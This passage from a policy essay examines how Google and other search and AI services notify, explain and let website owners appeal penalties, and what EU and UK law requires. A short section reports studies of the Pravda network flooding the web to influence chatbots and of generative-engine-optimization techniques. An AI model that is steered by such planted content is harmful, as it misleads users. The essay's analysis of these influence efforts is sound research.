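Search King's owner complained in 2003 that Google had given him no notice. About a decade later Matt Cutts, who ran Google's web spam team, said Google had started sending messages for "pretty much every manual action" that directly affects a site's ranking, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Now Reports “Practically 100%” Of Manual Actions*.

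Google receives more reconsideration requests when it sends more notices. Danny Sullivan, then a journalist and later Google's public liaison for search, reviewed the company's first published charts in Search Engine Land's *Google Charts “Manual Actions” Against Spam In Search For First Time*. Requests peaked in the last week of October 2010, when Google had upgraded its notification system and begun sending more messages. Manual actions peaked at 553,994 in one month, which Sullivan dated to June 2011.

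For several years Google also published an annual count of its messages, which Search Engine Land and another trade site, Search Engine Roundtable, reported.

| Year | Messages about manual actions | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | More than 4.3 million | Search Engine Land |
| 2016 | More than 9 million, described as web spam messages | Search Engine Land |
| 2017 | 6 million | Search Engine Land |
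| 2018 | About 4 million | Search Engine Roundtable |
| 2019 | About 4.3 million | Google |
| 2020 | 2.9 million | Search Engine Roundtable |

The 2020 figure appears to be the last in the series. The figures count messages, and one site can receive several, but 4.3 million a year is still about 490 an hour. Forum users doubted that people could review so many, and the Google employee whom Langton quoted replied that the team had tools for checking at scale. At this volume, a large search company can hardly argue that it can't tell site owners about penalties.

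Google attributed the fall in 2020 to its algorithms catching more spam automatically. That may well be good for searchers, but site owners get no message about an automated penalty, so a smaller share of penalties comes with notice as the software improves.

More recent figures suggest that this share has become small. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) counts 38,983,482 spam actions against whole domains in the first half of 2025. Software detected all but 89,564 (0.23%) of the violations. For the previous six months, Google's *EU DSA Report* counts 14,011,123 actions, with 61,314 violations that software missed. The number of violations software missed is the closest figure Google now publishes to a count of manual actions, but the two differ because a reviewer can also penalise a site that software found.

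Estimates of the wait for a reply are vague, and none of those cited here is a measured average. Cutts said in 2012 that a reply shouldn't take more than a couple of weeks, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Types Of Google Reconsideration Requests Responses* (2012). Search Engine Land's *Google handles reconsideration requests in batches* gives a day or two for malware and weeks to a few months for spam. In August 2026, Google's *Manual actions report* gave "several days or weeks", and longer for cases about links.

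In 2013, Sullivan looked for a chart of how often reconsideration requests succeed and found none, and Google doesn't seem to have published a success rate for spam penalties since. For hacked sites, Google (2017) reported that 84% of the owners who applied for reconsideration in 2016 succeeded in cleaning their sites. The rate for disputed penalties could be far lower, because the owners of hacked sites were victims of a crime, and both they and Google wanted the sites cleaned.

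In the same post, Google said that 61% of owners of hacked sites never received a notification, because they hadn't registered their sites with Search Console. If all of the other 39% had applied, and no one else had, the process would have succeeded for about a third of hacked sites (0.39 × 0.84 = 0.33). Eighteen months earlier, Google's *Helping hacked sites with reconsideration requests* (2015) had reported that 15% of a random sample of owners were dissatisfied with the process. The sample included only owners who had been through it, so it left out those who never heard that anything was wrong. The dissatisfied owners mostly wanted clearer notices and instructions.

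There is decent evidence that notice itself helps. *Remedying Web Hijacking* (Li, Ho and colleagues) covers 760,935 website hijackings. According to a summary by Google (2016), whose staff took part in the study, 75% of sites recovered when Google could email the owner through Search Console. Where it had no address for the owner, 54% recovered after a browser warning to visitors and 43% after a warning in search results. People who register with Search Console probably look after their sites better anyway, so some of the gap isn't due to the email.

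### What happens when Google does publish outcomes

The European transparency report includes results for complaints about Google's other services. The table covers the first half of 2025, and the last column leaves out complaints that ended without a decision.

| Service | Google kept its decision | Google reversed it | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 489,655 | 1,326,259 | 73% |
| Maps | 814,957 | 1,301,179 | 61% |
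| YouTube | 193,764 | 247,357 | 56% |
| Play (the app store) | 17,513 | 7,179 | 29% |
| Search | No figure | No figure | No figure |

Most of the YouTube reversals concerned limits on creators' advertising income. In Shopping, sellers appealed fewer than 0.07% of automated actions, so the 73% reversal rate among complaints is weak evidence about the rest. The two percentages that the lawyers used in Eldridge's case had the same problem. Still, Google usually reverses the Shopping and Maps decisions that people contest. The median complaint took two days on Maps and less than a day on the other three.

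Search received 4,718,034 complaints in those six months, more than any other service in the report, and Google published no outcomes for them. Many may have been unrelated to spam, since Google also removes pages from Search for copyright and privacy reasons. Microsoft publishes even less about Bing. Its *Bing EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* for the first half of 2026 counts 1,819 appeals, all about image and video tools. Under Microsoft's reading of the law, the owners of indexed websites are not users of its search engine.

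### Demotion with nobody to ask

Site owners can't use a reconsideration request to appeal an algorithmic demotion. Google's *Backlinks and reconsideration requests* (2013) told them that requests were for manual spam actions. One of the standard replies that Cutts listed in 2012 was that the site had no manual action against it, so the owner at least learned that no person had penalised it.

Google puts the "typical precision" of its automated spam detection at about 99%, meaning that about one detection in a hundred is wrong. At that rate, roughly 389,000 of the 38.9 million domains that the software detected over six months in early 2025 would be mistakes. This estimate is crude, because Google doesn't explain how it measured precision, and spammers register domains by the thousand and abandon them.

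If Google let these owners ask for a review, and 10% of the wrongly demoted and 1% of the spammers asked, it would receive about 424,000 requests. At 15 minutes each, as in the earlier estimates, reviewing them would take 106,000 hours, or the work of a little over a hundred people for six months. About one request in eleven would deserve to succeed, so reviewers would spend about 2.7 hours for each site they restored. That would rise to about 25 hours if owners of good sites were as reluctant to apply as spammers.

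Those figures cover spam, so they presumably leave out sites whose rankings fell because Google changed its criteria for a good page. The best-known such change is the "helpful content" update of September 2023.

Nate Hake, founder of the travel site Travel Lemming, told the FTC in a letter that the site lost more than 95% of its Google search traffic in a series of updates that began on 14 September 2023. The letter, which Travel Lemming published as *Google is Using AI to Censor Thousands of Independent Websites Like Mine* (2025), says that his team then spent nearly a year and a six-figure sum improving its guides and took most of its pages out of Google's index, but that the traffic did not recover.

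Google explained at the time that the system automatically identified content that seemed to have little value. It has since deleted the page with this explanation, which Hake quotes from an archived copy. The classification could last for months and would end once the unhelpful content had stayed away for long enough. Google gave site owners questions for judging their own work, but it didn't tell them whether the system had classified their sites or which pages were responsible. They had to guess both from the date their traffic fell. Google made the system part of its core ranking systems in March 2024, so owners no longer have a separate classification to ask about.

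In October 2024 Google invited Hake and 19 other site owners to its headquarters. He says that staff apologised, told the group that their sites hadn't deserved the demotions, and warned that their traffic might never return because AI had changed search. He cites a headline in The Verge from that month in which Google "can't guarantee" that independent sites will recover. If staff did say that the sites hadn't deserved the demotions, these were false exclusions by Google's own standard, and Google knew about them and had no procedure for correcting them.

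Other data suggest that many travel sites lost search traffic as Travel Lemming did, though its losses were unusually large. Hake cites an analysis by the marketing agency Digitaloft, which found that 78% of travel publishers lost search traffic during the updates and 32% lost more than 90% of it. Traffic across the network of Stay22, a company that works with travel sites, fell by 20% in October 2023. These figures don't show how many of the sites deserved to lose traffic.

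Some sites recovered a little. Discover Cars (2025), a car-hire company that tracks travel blogs, found that about 20% of bloggers gained 80% or more after Google's November 2024 update. A site that had lost 95% of its visitors and then gained 80% would have 9% of its old traffic. After the June 2025 update, Parata (2025), in *June 2025 Google Core Update Analysis*, saw signs of recovery among sites that the helpful content update had hit, but thought it too soon for a full recovery. These gains came with changes to the whole ranking system, so owners couldn't tell whether their own repairs had contributed.

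Hake's most serious charge is that large publishers get an appeal and small ones don't. His example is Forbes, which Google penalised for hosting outside material that took advantage of its reputation. Forbes used the reconsideration process and, he says, recovered within a few months. Hake also quotes Sullivan, by then at Google, as saying in August 2024 that the company was enforcing its policy against such material by hand because it would want to be exceedingly careful before automating it.

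The charge is wrong as a description of the rules. The millions of messages in the table above can't all have gone to media companies, and in 2013 the largest category was spam. A site of any size gets a notice and a review if a person penalised it. But Google chose which rules people would enforce. It assigned reviewers to an abuse that mainly tempts well-known sites, and gave about two months' warning, while software applied the standard under which travel blogs lost their readers. Hake has shown that the procedure is unequal in practice, but not that Google intended it to be.

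### Whether reasons teach spammers to evade

How much an explanation would help a spammer depends on what the notice contains.

| What the notice contains | What an honest owner can do with it | What a spammer gains |
|---|---|---|
| The rule broken | Look for that problem | He learns which trick failed |
| The pages affected | Repair or remove them | He learns which pages to move elsewhere |
| A dated fact, such as a blocklist entry from 2019 | Disprove it | Almost nothing |
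| Whether a person or a program decided | Choose between asking for a review and improving the site | Very little |
| The signals and their weights | Not much without a specialist | A list of things to fake |
| The score and the cutoff | See how far off she is | How much cheating will pass |

Google has disclosed the information in the first two rows in millions of notices, many of them to spammers, and in August 2026 it said it would continue. Each notice also shows that a person made the decision, because Google sends them only for manual actions. Google still withholds its signals, weights and cutoffs, and the nurse has to search the list of links herself. Outsiders can't measure how much the notices have helped spammers, but if Google had found them dangerous, it would probably have cut them back to a bare warning.

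Automated scores are riskier, because even a plain yes or no gives something away. Imagine a filter that demotes any site with more than a certain share of copied text. A spammer who wants to find the cutoff to the nearest 0.1% has about 1,000 possible values to choose from. Each clear answer lets him halve the range, so he needs about ten:

$$\log_2 1000 \approx 10$$

A spammer can already learn this by watching his traffic, but traffic changes for many reasons, whereas a prompt notice would give him a clear result every time. Sending notices in monthly batches would slow down a spammer with one site, but it wouldn't stop one with a thousand sites, who could test every value in the first month. So a service that sends notices about scores should probably limit them to sites with some history, which would include the nurse's site and exclude domains that a spammer registered last week.

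Notices about facts don't have this problem. Telling the nurse that her domain is on a gambling list doesn't reveal a cutoff, and the same notice to a real casino wouldn't help it change the fact that it is a casino.

### Pages written to influence chatbots

AI search is a newer target for manipulators. The most publicised example is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread and reported that the chatbots repeated them 33% of the time. Some commentators concluded that the network was "grooming" AI models by flooding their training data.

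Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, found much less disinformation than NewsGuard did. About 5% of the answers they collected from four chatbots repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to a Pravda site. The references were concentrated in answers to questions that mainstream outlets had barely covered, so the researchers think the chatbots cited Pravda because little else was available. The results differ partly because NewsGuard built its test from claims the Pravda network was known to push and wrote some prompts as a malicious user would. Neither test shows how often ordinary users meet this material. NewsGuard also had a commercial reason to publicise the problem, because it sells its ratings to AI companies.

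Ordinary businesses also rewrite pages to get cited, with mixed results. Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2024), in *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization*, found that adding statistics, quotations and references to a page could raise its visibility in AI answers by up to 40%, while stuffing it with keywords did little. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested similar techniques in *C-SEO Bench* and found that most did little or even hurt. Placing a page earlier in the material the model reads worked much better, and the gains shrank as more competitors used the same techniques.

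If that is right, the most important thing to keep secret is the ranking signals that decide which pages reach the model, and a notice needn't include them. Keeping individual decisions secret protects less against manipulators than it used to, because they can and will ask a chatbot the same question a hundred times and count the citations, which the nurse almost certainly won't do.

The findings on Pravda do give AI services a reason to be suspicious of unfamiliar sites on neglected subjects, including her Welsh pages. Software is also likely to be worse at judging those pages than English ones. In Google's own tests, automated moderation on Maps made the right decision 93% of the time in English, 76% in Irish and 72% in Maltese. Google listed 3,540 people who could review Maps content in English, and none for Irish or Maltese.

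## What European and UK law gives a demoted website

Google publishes those figures about its reviewers and their languages because an EU law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), requires it to. The act gives some people much of what Citron asked for in 2008, including written reasons and an appeal that software can't decide alone. It probably doesn't give these rights to the owners of websites that a search engine has demoted.

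The nurse couldn't use the Act anyway, because it protects people and businesses in the EU and she lives in Cardiff. Suppose she has a friend in Galway, a retired midwife who runs a similar blog, partly in Irish.

### Reasons and appeals for people who post

Article 17, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, applies to hosting services, the companies that store what their users upload. If a host restricts something because it is illegal or breaks the host's terms, it must send the user a "clear and specific statement of reasons". Restrictions include removal and "demoting content". The statement must set out the facts the host relied on, whether it used software, which law or term is in question and how to object. The host doesn't have to send one to users whose contact details it doesn't have, or to anyone who posted deceptive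 commercial material in bulk.

Article 20 adds a right to complain to the company itself. It applies to online platforms, which are hosts that also show their users' content to the public, but exempts most small ones. Users have at least six months to complain, free of charge, and the platform must reply with reasons and keep qualified staff in charge of the decisions. Under Article 21, users can also go to an outside body certified by a national regulator. That body can't force the platform to do anything, but the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins, and the user pays little or nothing.

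In *Fair Moderation Process* (2024), Martin Husovec, a law professor at the London School of Economics, calls these rules "due process regulation for companies". He thinks the fees are intentional, and counts the cost of lost disputes among the incentives that should push platforms to decide well the first time.

Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen* (2026) that appeals have already put millions of pieces of content back online. Google's results make this plausible. Across Shopping, Maps, YouTube and Play, it reversed its original decision in about two in three of the complaints it decided in the first half of 2025.

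If a blogging platform took down a midwife's blog of exercise advice, it would have to give her reasons, and she could probably take the dispute to an outside body. The same would apply if she posted the advice on Reddit and Reddit demoted the post for breaking its rules. If Google's search engine dropped her blog's copy of the advice from its results, she may have no right to either.

### Why a crawled site probably falls outside

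The Act arranges its duties in layers. VdA's *Digital Services Act*, a Portuguese law firm's guide, starts with the duties of every online intermediary, then lists extra ones for hosts, platforms, marketplaces, and finally very large platforms and very large search engines. Article 17 is in the hosts' layer, and Articles 20 and 21 are in the platforms' layer. An ordinary search engine has only the first layer of duties, and one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU also has the last. A search engine of either size owes website owners reasons and a complaint system only if the law also counts it as their host or platform.

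That seems unlikely. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* reproduces a definition under which a platform stores and spreads information "at the request of a recipient of the service". Google's crawler copied the midwife's pages without her asking Google to store anything.

There is an argument the other way, and it's a decent one for manual actions. Google lets owners ask it to crawl and index their pages, so if the midwife submitted her blog through Search Console, Google arguably holds the copy at her request. Its spam policies work much like terms of service, and a manual action is a demotion for breaking them. But Google also tells owners they needn't contact it, and it would probably have copied the blog anyway. Microsoft, as its transparency report showed, doesn't regard the owners of indexed sites as users of Bing.

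A search index is at least similar to a cache, so Husovec's account of caching services, which keep temporary copies of other people's material, suggests how little the law might give a demoted publisher. If such a service scans its customers' files for child abuse images and restricts someone's account, its rules have to be transparent and basically fair, but it doesn't have to justify the decision or hear an appeal.

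He also explains why Google counted 39 million spam actions against domains in a report under this Act yet told hardly any of the owners. The Act defines content moderation broadly enough to include demotion, but that definition mostly determines what companies must report. The right to reasons depends on the shorter list of decisions in Article 17.

Even if Google were the midwife's host, it would owe her reasons only if it acted on the ground that her content was illegal or broke its terms. Paddy Leerssen's article *An End to Shadow Banning?* (2023) is about this boundary between moderating content and curating it. (Shadow banning means hiding someone's posts without telling them.) A search engine has to put pages in some order, so a low position isn't a penalty in itself. If Google's software classified the midwife's blog as spam, that would be close to what Article 17 describes, but if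 it rated the blog less helpful than a hospital's page, she wouldn't have broken any of Google's terms.

The demotions that lost Travel Lemming its readers look like the second kind. Its owner would probably have received no reasons even under a generous reading of the law. A company that wanted to avoid giving reasons could describe more of its demotions as judgements of quality. Husovec agrees, "to a limited extent", that procedural rights should be stronger where the decision does more damage. On that view, a site that loses 95% of its search traffic should get about as much procedure as a user whose account a platform has closed, but the Act doesn't base procedural rights on the amount of damage.

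The European Media Freedom Act, which has applied since August 2025, comes closest to the prior hearing that Eldridge wanted. According to Virkkunen, a very large platform that wants to suspend or restrict a media company's content under its own terms must first send its reasons and give the company 24 hours to reply. She describes this as a duty on very large online platforms, and EU law classes Google Search and ChatGPT separately, as search engines. A newspaper can therefore expect a warning before Facebook hides its article but not before Google drops its site. The midwife would struggle to qualify as a media company, and because she checks her email only on Sundays, she could easily miss the 24-hour deadline.

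### What ChatGPT's designation adds

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the category that already contained Google Search and Bing. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* reports that OpenAI had declared that many monthly users in the EU. This was easily enough to qualify, so the question was whether a chatbot is a search engine. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes a definition under which a search engine lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". The Commission decided that ChatGPT fits, while calling it a "hybrid service".

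*Between Search and Platform* (2026), a paper from the AI governance think tank The Future Society, argues that ChatGPT is partly a platform too, since people can build custom applications on it. If the Commission had agreed, the builders of those applications might have gained the right to complain under Article 20, but the owners of the websites that ChatGPT reads would have gained nothing. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argues that ChatGPT is a host because it stores feedback from its users. That argument would not have helped website owners either, because ChatGPT would be hosting its users' feedback.

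According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the designation does require OpenAI to assess each year the risks that the service poses to society, assess them again before adding any feature likely to have a critical effect on them, undergo outside audits, and give approved researchers access to data. OpenAI has to comply by January 2027, and The Next Web puts the maximum fine at 6% of worldwide annual revenue.

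Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the risk assessment should cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers' visibility, because the Act names media pluralism as something to protect. They think the assessment could also cover training data, since how a model is made affects what it tells millions of people. If the Commission agrees, this would be the closest EU platform law comes to addressing training filters. They also list risks to public health, which might fit the midwife's case better than media pluralism.

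This is close to what Douek recommended, and it has the gaps her critics would expect. OpenAI writes the assessment and the Commission supervises it, but neither has to tell the owner of a missing site anything. The audit checks whether OpenAI has met its duties under the Act, so the company could pass without anyone estimating how many good sites its search overlooks. Researchers might learn more through the Act's access rights, which AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated systems, is already using to study whether Google's AI Overviews draw clicks away from news sites. Others could ask OpenAI for a sample of pages that ChatGPT retrieved but didn't cite.

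The designation may also not cover all of ChatGPT. The Next Web, drawing on a Politico report, explains that asking the chatbot to name the candidates in a local election should fall under the Act, while a conversation about whom to vote for may not. By that logic, the Act would cover a question about leaking urine when ChatGPT searches the web, but possibly not when it answers without searching, which is the only case where a training filter would make a difference. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function might still count as a "related system" that OpenAI has to assess. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU's move*, it is also still open which other duties apply to ChatGPT. The Commission will presumably settle some of this through its supervision, but slowly, since Verfassungsblog reports that the Commission's investigations typically take 18 to 24 months.

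Lawmakers probably didn't leave website owners out to save money. The same post cites estimates that the Act costs a single large platform between $150 million and €260 million a year. Hearing the 40,200 appeals in the earlier example would take 10,050 hours, which at €50 an hour comes to about €500,000, or 0.2% of the higher estimate. Ten times as many appeals would still cost only about 2% of that estimate.

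### The regulation that the EU may repeal

The EU's 2019 platform-to-business (P2B) regulation requires search engines to publish the main factors that determine their rankings. If a search engine demotes or delists a site after a third party complains, the regulation also lets the site's owner inspect the complaint. However, it protects only "corporate website users", meaning businesses that offer goods or services to consumers through a website, so a blog that sells nothing doesn't qualify.

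The regulation is still in force in December 2026, but the Commission has proposed repealing it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a November 2025 package to simplify EU digital law. According to *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* (Göhsl, 2026), the Commission argues that the Digital Services Act has made large parts of the regulation redundant.

The *Non-paper on the repeal of the P2B Regulation in the Digital omnibus*, an informal position paper by Austria, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands, objects that complaints under the Digital Services Act cover only illegal content and breaches of a platform's terms. The P2B Regulation lets national authorities handle complaints about rankings, and some of the four governments have received a notable number of them. A small business in Ghent, for example, can currently complain to a Belgian authority. The four governments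 doubt that EU-level enforcement would fill the gap left by repeal.

The Commission's proposal would keep a few articles until the end of 2032, but not the one on ranking, which applies to websites in a search engine. The articles it would keep include those on reasons and internal complaints, which protect businesses that sell through an intermediary such as a marketplace and have never applied to sites in a search engine.

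The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a working paper from June, describes a compromise in which member states would keep part of the regulation, with a review every three years. Ministers agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, as announced in the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but the European Parliament has to agree too. Parliament's talks have paused because of a split inside its largest party group, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a December article from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv.

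If the P2B regulation were repealed, legislators would have to write a new definition of a search engine for the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the biggest platforms, because the Act takes its definition from that regulation. Göhsl sees this as a chance to cover AI services. He worries that the current definition may not cover a chatbot that answers without referring to any websites. The Commission's reading of similar words in ChatGPT's case makes that less likely for answers that come from a web search.

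### Mediation with Google's permission

The Digital Markets Act applies to companies the EU has designated as "gatekeepers", and Google is one for search. Article 6(12) requires a gatekeeper to give business users fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory conditions of access, and to offer a way to settle disputes about them.

Under Google's conditions for sites in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), a page is eligible for indexing if it is on the public web and meets Google's technical requirements. Google reserves the right not to index an eligible page, because it chooses pages partly by what it thinks people will need to find. It may also remove a site that breaks the law or its spam policies, or one that makes relevant information harder to find. These conditions are very hard for Google to break, because it doesn't promise to index a site that meets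 them. Google also describes the business users whom the law protects as the operators of sites whose content is in its index, which fits poorly with complaints from owners whose sites were left out.

A website owner who objects to a demotion can use an appeal form and then, in some cases, mediation. *The Google Search Mediation Scheme* sets out the rules applied by CEDR, a London mediation body that Google appointed.

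1. She appeals to Google through its web form and loses.
2. She asks Google to agree to mediation. If it does, it gives her a code.
3. She applies to CEDR with the code and a summary of no more than 500 words.
4. CEDR asks Google to confirm that it agrees, and Google has ten business days to answer.
5. A mediator spends up to seven hours on the case, including an online session of about four hours, usually within 60 business days of her application.

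The scheme costs her nothing, and the mediator is independent. But Google has to consent before she can apply, and it can still refuse afterwards. CEDR writes that Google will consider every request in good faith. The mediator doesn't decide who is right, so if the two sides can't agree, the case ends about twelve weeks after she applied. CEDR puts its settlement rate at 85%, but that figure seems to describe its mediations in general, and it counts only disputes in which both sides were willing to talk.

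The scheme also excludes disputes about a site's "ranking, prominence or position" in the results, which rules out most demoted owners' complaints. A blog that has fallen from third place to three-hundredth is still in the index, so Google has arguably given it access.

### The site reputation case

The European Commission's best-known dispute with Google over demotion concerns Google's site reputation policy, which targets cases like the medical site with a casino page. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Won't Enforce Its Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions In Europe* (2026) dates the policy to March 2024 and the start of its enforcement in Europe to January 2025. Publishers objected because many of them earn money from commercial partners' pages, such as discount vouchers. In November 2025 the Commission, without waiting for individual owners to appeal, opened a case under the Digital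 Markets Act to find out whether the policy treated publishers fairly.

Google gave way in August 2026, before any ruling. Manual penalties under the policy no longer affect searches in the EEA from 30 August, according to Google, which also promised to lift the old ones. Search Engine Roundtable reported on 8 September that the change was live. Reviewers still issue the penalties, which still affect searches outside the EEA, so the casino page could rank well in Galway and badly in Cardiff. This is the first time Google has applied a spam policy differently depending on where the searcher is.

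Software does part of the reviewers' job instead. Google normally ranks a page on the presumption that it is about as good as the rest of its domain. Google can now separate a section from its site, which removes that presumption. The section gradually loses the main site's ranking signals as the systems learn to rank it by itself, so casino pages, for example, compete with other casino pages. Google describes the separation as neutral. It isn't a ranking signal and doesn't follow automatically from an old penalty, and Google ignores penalties that apply outside the EEA when it ranks the page inside.

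Publishers clearly benefit, because a penalty that could bury a whole section is gone. Google also promised EEA sites a new reconsideration process, with quick answers, more detailed reasons and a route to outside dispute resolution. But it did not promise to tell owners when it separates part of a site, and separation is now what affects European readers. An owner whose voucher page slides from third place to thirtieth over several months will find it hard to tell whether Google has separated the section or competitors have improved. An owner who did find out could perhaps use the new process to object, because Google offers it to anyone who disagrees with "the action taken on the domain".

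Google's offer of mediation is also hard to reconcile with CEDR's rules, which as of mid-August excluded disputes about ranking. Nearly any complaint about this policy is a dispute about ranking. Google limited its offer to "eligible sites", so few sites will qualify unless the scheme widens.

A Google spokesperson complained of "efforts to weaken our spam policies", and according to a Reuters item that Search Engine Roundtable reproduces, the company called the changes the largest reduction in quality of service in Search's history. Nobody has yet published an answer to whether European results have become worse. The case does show that pressure on a rule can help sites that never appealed. Every site with a penalty under the policy benefited in the EEA, including small ones that had never heard of Article 6(12). This depended on a regulator taking an interest, which it did in a rule that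 hurt newspapers.

### The UK's fair ranking requirement

UK law gives a demoted website more protection than EU law does, at least against Google. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition law, designated Google's search service as having "strategic market status", the UK's term for a dominant service. The CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* imposes a fair ranking requirement on Google. The requirement takes effect on 17 December 2026 and lasts until October 2030 unless the CMA changes it.

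The requirement defines a publisher as "any party that makes content available on the web", so the nurse counts even though she sells nothing and has no contract with Google. The midwife counts too, because the protection covers results that Google shows to people in the UK, whoever made the page and wherever they are.

The rule covers AI Overviews and AI Mode as well as ordinary results, but not advertising. Google has to use objective and non-discriminatory criteria. It must not consider whether a publisher advertises with it, has a commercial deal with it, has kept its content out of Google's AI features, or has used its legal rights against the company. On paper, this deals with the dishonesty that worried Grimmelmann, because Google can't favour the sources it pays. Google must also judge its own services by the same criteria as other companies' services, except while it tests a new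 feature for up to six months.

**Notice of changes.** Google must announce important changes to its rankings in advance. It must give at least 30 business days' notice of an "actionable" change, which is one that publishers can do something about, such as a new spam policy. It must give at least 15 for a "significant and explainable" change, which may shift rankings a good deal without giving publishers anything specific to fix. CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), the decision that explains the rules, gives the site reputation policy as an example of the first kind and BERT, a language model that Google built into its search in 2019, as an example of the second. Google doesn't have to announce everyday improvements or reveal anything that would help people manipulate its results.

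These are public announcements, so the nurse has to go and read them. If the rule had existed in September 2023, Google would probably have had to explain the "helpful content" update about three weeks before launching it. Travel Lemming would have known that a change was coming, but not whether the system had classified its own pages as unhelpful.

**Complaints about a change.** Publishers can tell Google that a change is harming a UK market in a way that doesn't reflect the change's stated purpose. If at least 50 different publishers do so within 30 business days of the rollout, Google must pass the details to the CMA, which may then discuss remedies with it. Travel bloggers might have had a case if Google meant to demote worthless pages but demoted good independent guides instead. A complaint only about one site's position relative to another doesn't count, so each blogger would have had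 to write about the market for travel advice rather than their own lost readers.

Fifty is a strange number to choose for small sites. If 1% of the owners whom a change harms get round to complaining, as in the earlier estimates, the change has to harm 5,000 publishers:

$$\frac{50}{0.01} = 5{,}000$$

There are far fewer than 5,000 health blogs in Welsh, so a mistake affecting all of them would very likely go unreported by this route. A newspaper group with 50 local titles could reach the threshold alone, because the CMA counts separate brands and sites as different publishers even when one company owns them. The mattress company with hundreds of sites could presumably do the same. The CMA can still hear from others who don't meet the threshold. It plans to gather publishers' views throughout, and the nurse can write to it directly.

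**Manual actions.** When an owner asks Google to reconsider a manual action, Google must give a substantive response. The CMA's notes set a standard of 14 business days, an improvement on "several days or weeks". Because the deadline is in the notes and not in the requirement itself, Google can take a different approach if it can show that it still complies. Google must also offer an outside way of settling disputes to publishers that it has manually excluded from its index. In the consultation, it supported extending the mechanism that it already offers in the EU, so the nurse may meet the same mediators. It's less clear whether Google could still insist on its own consent when UK law obliges it to provide the service.

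### What publishers asked for in the UK

The CMA consulted on a draft in January 2026. According to its final decision, several publishers wanted the complaints process to cover automated decisions as well as manual ones. DMG Media (the owner of the Daily Mail), the News Media Alliance, the review site Yelp and the sex toy retailer Lovehoney all wanted appeals to cover more than removal from the index. The CMA accepted very little of what they asked for.

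| What publishers and other businesses asked for | What the CMA decided |
|---|---|
| Complaints about the automated application of policies | Individual replies for manual actions only |
| Independent appeals for complaints that Google doesn't resolve | Dispute settlement only after manual removal from the index |
| Three to six months' notice of major changes | 30 or 15 business days, as a minimum |
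| Objective criteria that outsiders can verify | No definition of "objective" |
| A test of harm based on lost traffic or revenue | A count of 50 publishers |
| An independent audit at the start, which the CMA had itself proposed | An implementation plan that Google writes |

Google won more of its points. The draft would have required Google to examine whether a policy was distorting a market and publish a report. Google replied that this was the regulator's job, and the CMA agreed, so publishers lost the published report. Google also suggested the number 50, but it wanted to count only complaints about similar issues, and the CMA dropped that condition. The CMA refused to cut compliance reports in the first year from one every six months to one a year, as Google had wanted, or to exempt improvements to existing features from the rule on equal treatment.

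The CMA gave almost no reasons for the decision that matters most to small sites, its refusal to extend appeals beyond manual exclusions. It simply found its own narrower proposal "effective and proportionate". Google had argued that it couldn't log every complaint about every change in ranking. That is convincing for ordinary ranking, where some site always moves down, but much less so for automated spam detection, where Google applies a published policy to a particular site and, by its own estimate, makes a mistake in about one case in a hundred. The CMA estimated that an increase of less than 0.01% in the value of Google's search service would cover the cost of the whole package. It evidently had room to require more, but its decision doesn't estimate what a wider appeal would cost.

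The CMA may revisit two of the refusals. During the first six months it plans to discuss three policies with Google, including SafeSearch, the filter that hides explicit results. Such a filter could easily hide the nurse's page on sex after childbirth, and if software made the decision she would have no right to a reply. The CMA also kept the power to commission an expert report if it isn't satisfied with Google's own account of its compliance.

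The fair ranking requirement does not cover training. Two weeks earlier, the CMA imposed a separate UK requirement that lets publishers opt out of Google's AI features. It also obliges Google to publish an explanation of how it uses publishers' content in its generative AI, including for training, and to give publishers figures on how people engage with their content in AI search. A publisher who suspects that a training filter has excluded her site gets only that general explanation.

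### Who gets notice, reasons and an appeal

The UK entries in this table apply from 17 December 2026, except for the duty to explain the use of content in training. OpenAI's duties apply from January 2027. The table leaves out the P2B regulation's rights for businesses, which may not remain in force.

| | Notice | Reasons | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual penalty | Yes, in Google's Search Console | The type of violation and the pages affected; in the UK, a substantive reply to a reconsideration request within 14 business days | To Google itself; then mediation in the EEA if Google agrees, and dispute settlement in the UK for sites removed from the index |
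| Algorithmic demotion | None to the owner; in the UK, public notice of important changes | General information about ranking | None; in the UK, feedback reaches the CMA if 50 publishers complain about the same change |
| AI answer selection | Google: the same as for algorithmic demotion. ChatGPT: none | Google: general information. OpenAI: a risk assessment under the Commission's supervision | None |
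| Training filter | None | None about a particular site; in the UK, Google must explain in general terms how it uses publishers' content | None |

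## What credit scoring law offers as a model

When an American bank refuses a small business a loan, the business has more rights than any owner in that table whose site a program has demoted. The bank has to answer within 30 days, and the business can find out why it was refused. Citron and Pasquale also used credit scoring as their example when they argued for notice and appeal, and the law on it is old enough to have a track record.

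### What a refused borrower can do

If a bank's software turns down someone's car loan application, two US federal laws help the applicant. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in lending, makes the bank explain its decision. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) covers the records the bank relied on.

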